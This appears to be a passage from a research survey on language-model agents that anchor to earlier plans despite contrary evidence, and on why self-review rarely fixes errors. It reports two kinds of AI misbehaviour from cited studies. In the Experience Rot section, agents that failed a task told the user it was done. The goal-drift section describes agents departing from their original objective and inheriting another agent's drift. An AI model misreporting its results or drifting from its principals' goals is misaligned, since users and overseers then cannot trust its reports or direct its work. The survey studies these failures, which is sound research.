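A fair test would need to vary both the agent's plan and the strength of the evidence against it. In the earlier example of the British company's customer records, the agent starts with a plan to read dates with the day first, then finds dates such as 04/25/2022 that make sense only with the month first. The experimenter can change the plan or the strength of that evidence and see how the agent reads the ambiguous date 05/04/2022.

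| What the history contains | Agent that weighs the evidence well | Agent that anchors | Agent that changes too easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day-first plan and several dates that require the month first | Month first | Day first | Month first |
| The same dates without the plan | Month first | Month first | Month first |
| The day-first plan and one customer with an American phone number | Day first | Day first | Month first |

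Without the second row, the experimenter could not tell anchoring from a failure to understand the dates. The third row is needed because an instruction to reconsider constantly would fix the error in the first row but also make the agent abandon good plans.

Deleting the sentence that states the plan may not be enough to remove it, because the agent's earlier actions can also show the plan. If the agent has already entered 19 dates with the day first, those 19 examples remain. The experimenter could leave dates out of the early records and replace the stated plan with neutral text of the same length, which would also control for long-context decline. The database should be identical in every run, because an agent with fewer records to correct has less reason to keep its old reading.

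An agent that only copies the format of earlier entries could also appear to be anchoring. Asking for the name of the month instead of another numerical date would make such copying less likely. The agent must also be able to complete the task when it has all the relevant facts from the start. Huang and colleagues include this control in their navigation task.

Finally, the experiment should measure belief separately from action, since an agent can change its mind and still have good reason to finish its plan. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tests an agent's belief before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. These tests can show whether the agent formed a false expectation when it acted and then failed to correct it, as the agents in that study did. Asking an agent what it believes may prompt it to reconsider, so it is safer to ask in a separate copy of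 the context.

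## Evidence that agents keep a plan or belief after contrary observations

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent plans to collect sales figures from an online data service and then receives a notice that the service has closed. If the agent keeps its plan, it may have missed the notice, misread it, or understood it but given more weight to what it already believed. These failures call for different remedies.

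| Explanation | What the agent does | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Passes over the notice or never opens it | Putting the notice next to the request the agent is working on |
| Misread | Takes the closure for a temporary fault | Spelling out what the notice means |
| Outweighed | Understands the notice but expects the service to work because it worked before | Removing the earlier success from the history |

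Any of these can be plan anchoring if the earlier plan causes it, for example by stopping the agent from looking for new information. To show that the plan is the cause, a study has to compare the agent with one that has the same evidence but no earlier plan.

### Tasks that change partway through

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which something changes while the agent is working. For example, flight prices may change after an agent has compared them to find the cheapest. The researchers checked that each change made the original sequence of tool calls fail, so an agent could not succeed by carrying on with it. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent must recognize this and tell the user.

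The best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4 percent of the tasks. When the researchers removed the changes from the tasks, all four models they retested did better.

Hui and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs. In many failures, the agent kept calling the same tools with similar arguments instead of checking the current state. One agent repeatedly tried a route after a blockage closed it. Other agents saw that something was wrong but misjudged the cause, for example by treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault.

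These patterns fit anchoring and misreading, but the study doesn't isolate either. It doesn't include an agent that starts after the change and so has no old plan to keep. A task that changes also takes more work, so even an agent that updated perfectly might score lower on it.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* comes closer to measuring belief. In one of its examples, an agent in the household simulation ALFWorld sees a knife on a countertop and then goes looking for a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just seen. They then asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact and measured its leaning toward "yes" as

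β = [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with the history − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] without it,

where ℓ is the score the model gives to each word as the start of its answer. Subtracting the second part removes any general tendency to say yes or no to that question.

Before the action that revealed the fact, the agents leaned only slightly either way. After acting but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly toward the wrong answer. The result moved them a little toward the right answer, but on average they remained wrong.

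The researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored the observation, which limits this finding because such an agent would be expected to still be wrong afterward. To show that the false expectation caused agents to ignore the observation, the researchers would also need cases in which an agent had an equally false expectation but used the observation.

The researchers next added an accurate description of the current state to the history. The agents' beliefs became correct and their success rate rose markedly, so they could use the information once they accepted it. But a second, plainer statement would also help an agent that had overlooked or misread the original observation. The result therefore shows that lacking the correct belief contributed to the agents' failures, but not why they lacked it.

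In the study's proposed remedy, the agent predicts the result of each action, compares the prediction with what it sees and rewrites its description of the situation. With DeepSeek V3.2, this raised the success rate by 4.3 to 8.0 percentage points for an agent that otherwise wrote no reasoning. For an agent that already reasoned before each action, the gain was only 0.7 to 3.1 points, so some of the larger gain may have come from reasoning in general.

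### When past success becomes misleading

For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's participants field is called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. An agent first completes a task on one version, then gets a similar task on either the same version or the other one. For comparison, a third group of fresh agents does only the final task.

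The service gives no warning of the change. If an agent writes `attendees` when the field is now `guests`, the service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field and stores an event without participants. The agent can find the current rules by searching the documentation, and in some conditions the tool definition in its context already lists the new field.

Six models took part, and the table shows how often they completed the final task.

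| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives the range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The drop from 63 to 23 percent is weak evidence of anchoring. Incomplete documentation may give the priority range as 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. If 1 was highest last time, using 1 again is reasonable, and none of the agent's observations contradict that choice.

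The best test is the condition in which the tool definition lists the new field. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49 percent of these tasks, while agents without experience did not have this problem. Both groups saw the same definition, so the earlier task must have caused the difference. In nearly all the failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

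More experience made the problem worse. The success rate after a change fell from 46 percent with one earlier task to 33 percent with three and 26 percent with ten. A longer run of successes gives an agent more reason to trust its old method, but it doesn't justify ignoring a definition that specifies a different field.

The design isolates the effect of earlier experience, but agents may have copied that experience rather than believed it still applied. They also reused details that the task left open, such as the format of the start time, much as Gumaan's small models reproduced failed calls. A change lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was in the conversation, but by 20 to 30 points when the agent had it only as notes or a reusable script. Many of those notes still recorded the old field or value.

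Xu and colleagues also replaced the agent's own work on an earlier task with a version they had written. When that version included a step that checked the stored result, agents succeeded 88 percent of the time after a change, compared with 46 percent after their own work. The agents had copied the checking step along with the outdated call. Without that step, they succeeded 58 percent of the time. An experiment that uses a tidy history written by researchers can therefore make agents look more adaptable than they are.

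### Committing before the evidence is in

Several studies measure how early or how firmly agents commit to a plan, which is easier than showing that they fail to change it when they should. Huang and colleagues compared agents that guess missing facts with agents that plan only from what they have seen, and set the level of commitment through the agents' instructions. Their program also asked for a new plan whenever the environment rejected an action, so agents had little opportunity to keep a failed plan. The two groups had similar success rates, which shows that a wrong guess need not do lasting harm when the error is explicit.

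Another result from the same study is more suggestive. In a navigation task, the researchers told some agents how often one room lay in a given direction from another, such as 83 percent of the time. When the models wrote a formal map for a planning program, they often recorded these likely connections as certain. But the statistics were accurate, and the study did not test how the models would respond to misleading ones.

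Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment inside the network. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 research questions, running each question ten times with random sampling. At a given step of each run, they recorded the hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the network computes as it processes the text. They then calculated

S = the average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j,

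where hᵢ is the hidden state in run i. The cosine is 1 when two such lists point in exactly the same direction. A high value of S means that repeated runs of the same question have reached similar internal states.

Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at step 4 also had runs that varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The similarity of the retrieved text predicted this variation better (−0.63), and after accounting for it, the hidden states added almost nothing. Runs that retrieve the same documents should have similar hidden states, so the first correlation may not show that the agent had settled on an approach by step 4.

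The measure also fails to separate sound conclusions from premature ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for questions it consistently got wrong. Mehta and Datta conclude that the measure detects stability but can't by itself show that an agent committed too soon. They never gave an agent evidence against its view to see whether it would change course, so the study isn't evidence of anchoring.

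In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started a GPT-4o research agent from either the most or the least plausible one. The agent later found evidence contradicting 24.0 percent of its accepted conclusions when it started from the most plausible belief, and 46.4 percent when it started from the least plausible.

That difference could arise even if the agent dropped every contradicted conclusion immediately, because a poor starting belief is more likely to meet contrary evidence. The final reports are better evidence of lasting damage. On one benchmark, they contained 17.5 percent of the reference findings after the best starting belief and 12.9 percent after the worst. The agent may have kept the bad belief, or it may have dropped it after using some of its ten research rounds on it.

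Agents can improve a plan when the program around them makes them reconsider it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) had GPT-5 nano plan and attempt 104 tasks on live websites. If the model repeatedly failed to reach a subgoal, the program triggered a check of whether the plan was worth saving, then had the model revise or replace it. One round of replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed.

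The revised plans matched human-written plans less closely. Before replanning, 60.6 percent of the steps in the human plans exactly matched a step in the model's plain-language plan, and afterward 56.1 percent did. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that exploring the site made the plans easier to carry out. The extra round may also have helped simply because it gave the agent more chances to act.

This experiment doesn't show that the agent would have kept its old plan if left alone. Even when people supplied the plan, the agent finished only 36.4 percent of tasks, which means many failures came from errors in carrying out the steps. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page.

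### Early answers in a conversation

A chatbot can face a similar problem when a user explains a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One simulated user begins by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

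Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance was 95 percent of its original level, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. The models often guessed missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied the real details.

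Results also became much less consistent. A model's better attempts at a given instruction were only 16 percent worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled. One would expect this if much depended on whether an early guess was right. However, the models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation, which would cause errors even without an early answer to keep.

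In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a visible first answer more directly. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final choice. They left the first answer visible in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others.

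The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could give it any answer and any accuracy. They could also calculate how much the advice should matter. If the model has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

A model should switch answers only if a disagreeing adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. For example, a model that is 80 percent sure should still be 63 percent sure after an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees.

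Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer after contrary advice in 85.0 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 39.2 percent when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible.

Gemma switched far too readily when its answer was hidden, as shown by the points at which it switched half the time. This result is therefore weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems by itself.

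| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time provides no information, but Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence in its own answer was at least 77 percent. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed with Gemma's answer had almost exactly the right effect.

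The two biases partly canceled out. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Showing the answer therefore brought Gemma's confidence closer to the right level. By the standard for reasonable persistence, changing answers less often isn't necessarily a fault.

### Continuing another agent's drift

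An agent can also follow its past behavior instead of its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its original objective. Every agent drifted under pressure to pursue a competing goal. Agents drifted more after working longer on an instrumental goal, which is a step toward the main objective.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated stock-trading environment. Most kept to their objective, even under pressure. But when the same models started from the recorded history of a weaker agent that had drifted from its objective, they often drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this.

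The result is good evidence that a history can change an agent's behavior, because the models were robust without it. It is weaker evidence of plan anchoring as defined here, because the recorded behavior conflicted with the original objective, whereas plan anchoring requires a conflict between a plan and a later observation. A model might continue the drift because it copies earlier trades or assumes that whoever made them had a good reason. A model's success at following the order of priority among its instructions in other tests poorly predicted whether it would drift, so the problem may not be a general failure to obey the original instruction.

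### Unnoticed, misread or outweighed

The best evidence from agent tasks involves information that the agent never looked for or passed over. Xu and colleagues counted how often agents searched the documentation before acting. When only the documentation named the correct fields, agents without experience searched it in every run. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6 percent of runs, whether that experience was current or outdated.

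Xu and colleagues then changed what the agents saw, using tasks with complete documentation and outdated experience.

| Addition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Version numbers and a notice that the service had changed | 50% |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the general instructions | 29% |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% |
| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% |

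The agents almost always followed the documentation once it was next to the request. Reading it would have helped much less if they had trusted their experience more than the documentation. Their experience seems to have stopped them from checking it. This is still anchoring, but it calls for a different remedy than stubbornness would.

Checking the result also worked. Agents corrected the mistake in 94 of the 97 runs in which they used the outdated method and then looked at what the service had stored. Telling agents to check every result raised success to 91 percent, but they then needed more than twice as many model calls as agents with up-to-date experience.

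In a few failures, the agent does seem to have noticed contrary evidence but given more weight to its earlier belief. In another test, success rose from 45 to 79 percent when the service returned the stored event or task after every change. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the error and made no further change. It may have overlooked the error or dismissed it. In one clearer case, the model noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed `duration_minutes`, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

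Agents also misread observations, as when they misdiagnosed faults in Hui and colleagues' tasks and in the Terminal-Bench runs of Zhao, Li and colleagues. Neither study compares these agents with ones starting fresh, so it is unclear whether an earlier plan made the misreading more likely.

The belief questions in *Seeing Isn't Believing* make it less likely that the agents simply overlooked the observation in its 100 cases. A direct question about the knife should draw attention to it, yet the agents still tended to answer wrongly. They might have misread the observation or given it too little weight, and their answers don't show which.

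Laban and Hayashi's experiment offers a similar clue. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated every requirement in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored 66.5 and 84.4. The latest user message contained the complete list in both cases, so forgotten requirements are unlikely to explain the gap. The earlier conversation contained the model's wrong answers but also made the context longer, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites other work in which removing all of a model's earlier replies sometimes didn't harm the conversation.

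The strongest evidence for outweighing comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who repeated their experiment but told Gemma that the visible first answer came from a different model. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2 percent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bias toward the first answer disappeared, even though Gemma could still copy that answer and could notice the advice just as easily.

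A further test by Kumaran and colleagues is evidence against simple copying. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly, and sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 percent of these planted wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own. It was evidently still processing the question, and it gave extra weight to an answer because that answer was presented as its own.

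## Why asking a model to check its own work often fails

In many experiments, asking a model to review its own answer left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, even though a review is a natural remedy if a model favors an answer because it is presented as the model's own.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

Correcting an error takes three abilities. Suppose a model adds up a list of invoices and writes one amount as 240 instead of 420. It notices the error if it doubts the total, locates it if it finds the wrong amount, and repairs it if it enters the right amount and recalculates. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might redo the whole sum and get the right total without finding out which amount was wrong.

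Outside help can supply some of the three.

| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| Only a request to check its work | Notice, locate and repair |
| A failed test | Locate and repair |
| An error message that names the faulty line | Repair |
| A person's remark that gives the right value | Use the value and redo any later steps |

Only the first row of the table covers unaided self-correction, which excludes an agent's recoveries after feedback from software. Error messages don't always help as much as they appear to in the table, because a program can crash many lines after the mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues found that notes supplying the correct value can also help.

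### Early evidence that review can lower accuracy

A model may defend a claim that it can recognize as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each question was about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is really 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

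Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims when asked about them in a new conversation, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. But the researchers had already picked out the false claims for the models, and the new conversation didn't include the answer that the claim had supported. They also asked only about false claims, so the figures don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

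Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a more ordinary kind of review, in which the model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Review guided by the correct answers |
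|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column explains some earlier reports of success. In those studies, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

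The GPT-4 results come from 200 questions per test, so the first drop in mathematics amounts to eight answers. But other models also got worse, and Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent after two reviews. The wording of the request made a difference. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5 to 91.0 percent.

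Other apparent gains came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task with set requirements, self-review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with an earlier study's prompts. When the researchers put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-review lowered that to 75.1.

A fair comparison also has to count the extra computation. In another test, copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems, producing nine responses per problem, and got 83.0 percent right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2 percent right.

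### How misses and false alarms decide the result

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a wrong answer, or it can raise a false alarm about a right one. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the review, m the share of wrong answers that the reviewer misses, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. Let r be the chance that the model repairs a wrong answer after rejecting it. If every right answer that the reviewer rejects becomes wrong, accuracy after the review is

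p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − m)r.

Suppose the reviewer misses 40 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of right ones, and the model fixes half of the errors the reviewer catches. The review's effect on accuracy then depends on how often the model's first answers were right.

| Right before review, per 100 | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review | False-alarm rate at which review stops helping |
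|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 30% |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 82 | 7.5% |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 | 1.6% |

The same reviewer greatly helps the weakest model but harms the strongest one, which has few errors to fix and many right answers that the reviewer can wrongly reject. Even if the strongest model returned to its wrongly rejected answers half the time, its accuracy would drop to about 94 percent. A reviewer that knows the correct answers never rejects a right one, so it can't lower accuracy. Good software tests come close to this, but only for the errors they cover.

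When a model checks its own work, it is likely to miss its hardest errors. A model that misread a question the first time may well misread it again during the review.

Language models often fail to find the mistake in a step-by-step solution. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one sorting solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. The models being tested had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 52.9 percent of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked.

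Asking about each step separately, instead of about the whole solution, made false alarms more common. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If each check had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a correct ten-step solution would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, it could often fix it, with little harm to solutions that were already correct. Locating errors therefore seemed to be harder than fixing them. Most of the models were checking PaLM 2's work rather than their own, so bias toward their own answers wasn't the only cause of the difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still had trouble finding the first error in a student's work when they were given a reference solution.

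*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no study that reliably showed a model improving its own answers in general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback or extensive training in correction. It also worked in a few tasks that suit it unusually well, such as those where the model can check each part of an answer separately. The main difficulty was producing accurate feedback, rather than acting on it.

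The survey also explains why published results seemed to contradict each other. Some studies gave the model a search engine to review its answer but not to write the first one. These studies showed that a search engine helps, but not that review improves on the best answer the model could have given with the same tools.

Since then, developers have trained many models to reason at length and revise as they go. Researchers have also begun to test whether a model fails to correct an error because it lacks the ability or because the error is in text it wrote itself.

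### The same error in someone else's words

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3", which the model may continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. If A(own) and A(user) are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions, the blind spot is

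1 − A(own) / A(user).

The blind spot is 0 percent if the model does equally well in both conditions and 100 percent if it never corrects the error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Type of error | In the model's reply | In the user's message | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
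|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a trivial question | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| A planted mistake in a school mathematics solution | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| A real mistake from a model's solution to a harder problem | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so the models could often correct these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui traces this to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in the examples that developers use to train ordinary chat models, but common in examples written by reasoning models.

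Part of the gap may arise simply because a model can end a reply that already contains an answer, but has to write something in response to a user. Adding "Wait" keeps the model from stopping and also hints that something is wrong. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. By the earlier calculation, losing right answers this way could cancel the benefit for a model that is usually right.

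Measurements of internal activity support the idea that the speaker's role matters. Tsui measured the average difference in activity between the two conditions, then subtracted it while a model continued from an error in its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on the planted mathematics errors from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely shifted activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

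Errors that models make naturally are much harder for them to correct. Tsui took errors that three small models had left uncorrected and showed each model its own errors as a user's work. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may be unable to solve these problems, whoever appears to have written the answer. The much higher rates in the prime-number experiment came from questions about a single claim that was easy to check.

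Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered the written reasoning of several open models, and the models often corrected the planted errors within the same reply, even without training in long reasoning. Sometimes a model acknowledged the error, and sometimes it just continued with the right value. A model that is still reasoning may have more opportunity to recover than one that has already reached an answer, which could explain some of the difference from Tsui's result.

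### Changing the label on a message

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the speaker's role in a slightly different way. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work and identify any mistake. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a block labeled as memory. They then measured how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The table covers arithmetic, with 30 problems per model.

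| Model | Claim only in its reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% | 90% |

At least one new label produced a clear improvement, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim explains little of this improvement. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 23 percent of the time when Chen and colleagues repeated it inside the model's own reasoning, and 70 percent of the time when they presented the same copy as memory.

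However, the models were not much better at reaching the right final answer. When the claim appeared only in its reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B rarely pointed out the error but still got 77 percent of the final answers right. With the claim presented as memory, it got 80 percent right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of right answers fell from 70 to 57 percent, which could also be due to chance. The models often recalculated the value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong.

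The new label therefore mainly helps a model report an error. This is useful if another program or a person needs to know about the mistake, but it is weaker evidence that the model will do the task better.

General warnings to be suspicious did not have the same effect as the new label. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it explicitly rejected the false claim only 3 percent of the time. A general warning doesn't identify which of the model's many statements to question. Repeating the false claim under the new label does, but someone must already know which claim is wrong.

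The exact label also mattered. When the nonsense word "xqzy" replaced "memory", Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 30 percent of the time, no better than the 33 percent when the claim was put in brackets without any new role. The improvement seems to depend on the meaning of "memory" as well as on who appears to be speaking.

Models can also trust a claim too much because it appears in their own reasoning. On problems it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a false claim 83 percent of the time when the claim was planted in its reasoning, but at most 3 percent of the time when it came from outside. The model accepted an outside claim 70 percent of the time when the prompt told it to treat the memory containing the claim as true and not to check it.

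### Whether current models still show the gap

Newer models and models trained to reason often show a smaller gap. In Tsui's tests, the blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for the later Claude Sonnet 4, while models trained to reason showed little or none. In trials by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the false claim all 57 times, wherever the claim appeared. GPT-4.1, which is not trained to reason, did so in 82 percent of cases when the claim was only in its own reasoning. But Qwen3-30B improved by 30 points with the memory label even though it was reasoning.

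Neither study tested a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the current leading models have this problem. Tsui's experiment is also hard to repeat on them because most commercial providers don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply.

### Checking at every turn

On a long task, each check also adds text to the agent's context and can itself go wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-sum task. On each turn, they told the model to check its last reported total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number.

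Self-checking improved the accuracy of Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning in the early turns. But the checks made every reply much longer, so the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. In their written reasoning, they spent a long time on the checks and often got them wrong, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes.

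A full check can be less reliable than the step it is meant to protect. Suppose a model looks up and adds a number correctly 99.9 percent of the time. An ordinary turn requires one such addition, but recalculating the total after 100 turns requires 100, and all of them come out right only about 90 percent of the time. If the model recalculated the total on every turn, it would make 5,050 additions over the run instead of 100.

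When the old and new totals disagree, the model also has to decide which to trust. Checking only the latest addition would take far less work but would not catch a wrong total carried forward from an earlier turn.

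## Whether larger and reasoning-trained models resist the effect

Telling a model to check its total on every turn did not stop self-conditioning in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues also tested larger models and thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Larger models made fewer errors but still got worse when their history contained errors. Thinking models kept their accuracy, though it is unclear why.

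### Larger models make fewer errors but still react to them

Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, tested at 4 to 32 billion parameters, larger models kept a correct total for many more turns. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because the prompt contains everything the task requires. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits that do the same job, so their errors average out. They tried to imitate this by sampling several answers per turn from Gemma3 12B and taking a majority vote. Voting used as many tokens as written reasoning would have but improved accuracy only slightly.

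Larger models also did better in Serval's ledger test. Without added text, Qwen3-8B made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, while Qwen3-4B made 17 first errors in 4,408 steps. The 14B and 32B models recognized duplicates better than the 8B model did.

After a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed almost perfect. But all three became less accurate as the rate of errors planted in the history rose.

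Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with model size. The effect is hard to compare across sizes because the models start with different accuracy. If a small model is right 40 percent of the time after a correct history, it can't lose more than 40 percentage points, while a model that starts near 100 percent can lose nearly 100.

The proposed explanation compares the effect to in-context learning. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, and those patterns could include mistakes. The experiment doesn't test this directly. A direct test could check whether the models that gain most from correct examples also lose most from wrong ones.

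A larger model can be more sensitive to errors and still make fewer of them. In the earlier straight-line example, a model with an error rate of 2 percent after a clean history and a sensitivity to past errors (c) of 0.5 drifted toward an error rate of 4 percent. A large model that starts at 0.2 percent but has a c of 0.8 would drift toward only 1 percent. But if both started with a history full of errors, the large model would do worse, with an error rate of about 80 percent compared with 52 percent for the smaller one.

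A model's general ability doesn't fully predict how well it recovers from errors. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a growing Python program through a chain of tasks. If a unit test failed, the model got one chance to fix the program. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered most often, but some smaller models also recovered well despite completing only moderately long chains. Failed tests alerted the models to errors, so the study did not measure unaided self-correction.

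### Thinking models in the running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same at every induced error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

In tests of Gemma3 models with errors planted in their reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary model to think step by step, did not have this effect. The researchers had to leave the earlier reasoning in these models' histories because when they removed it, the models saw only bare answers, copied that format and stopped reasoning.

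An early version of the paper's abstract said that recent thinking models "do not self-condition". The revised abstract says that thinking mitigates the effect, though the main text still says that thinking "fixes" it. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since the result comes from one family of models on one very simple task.

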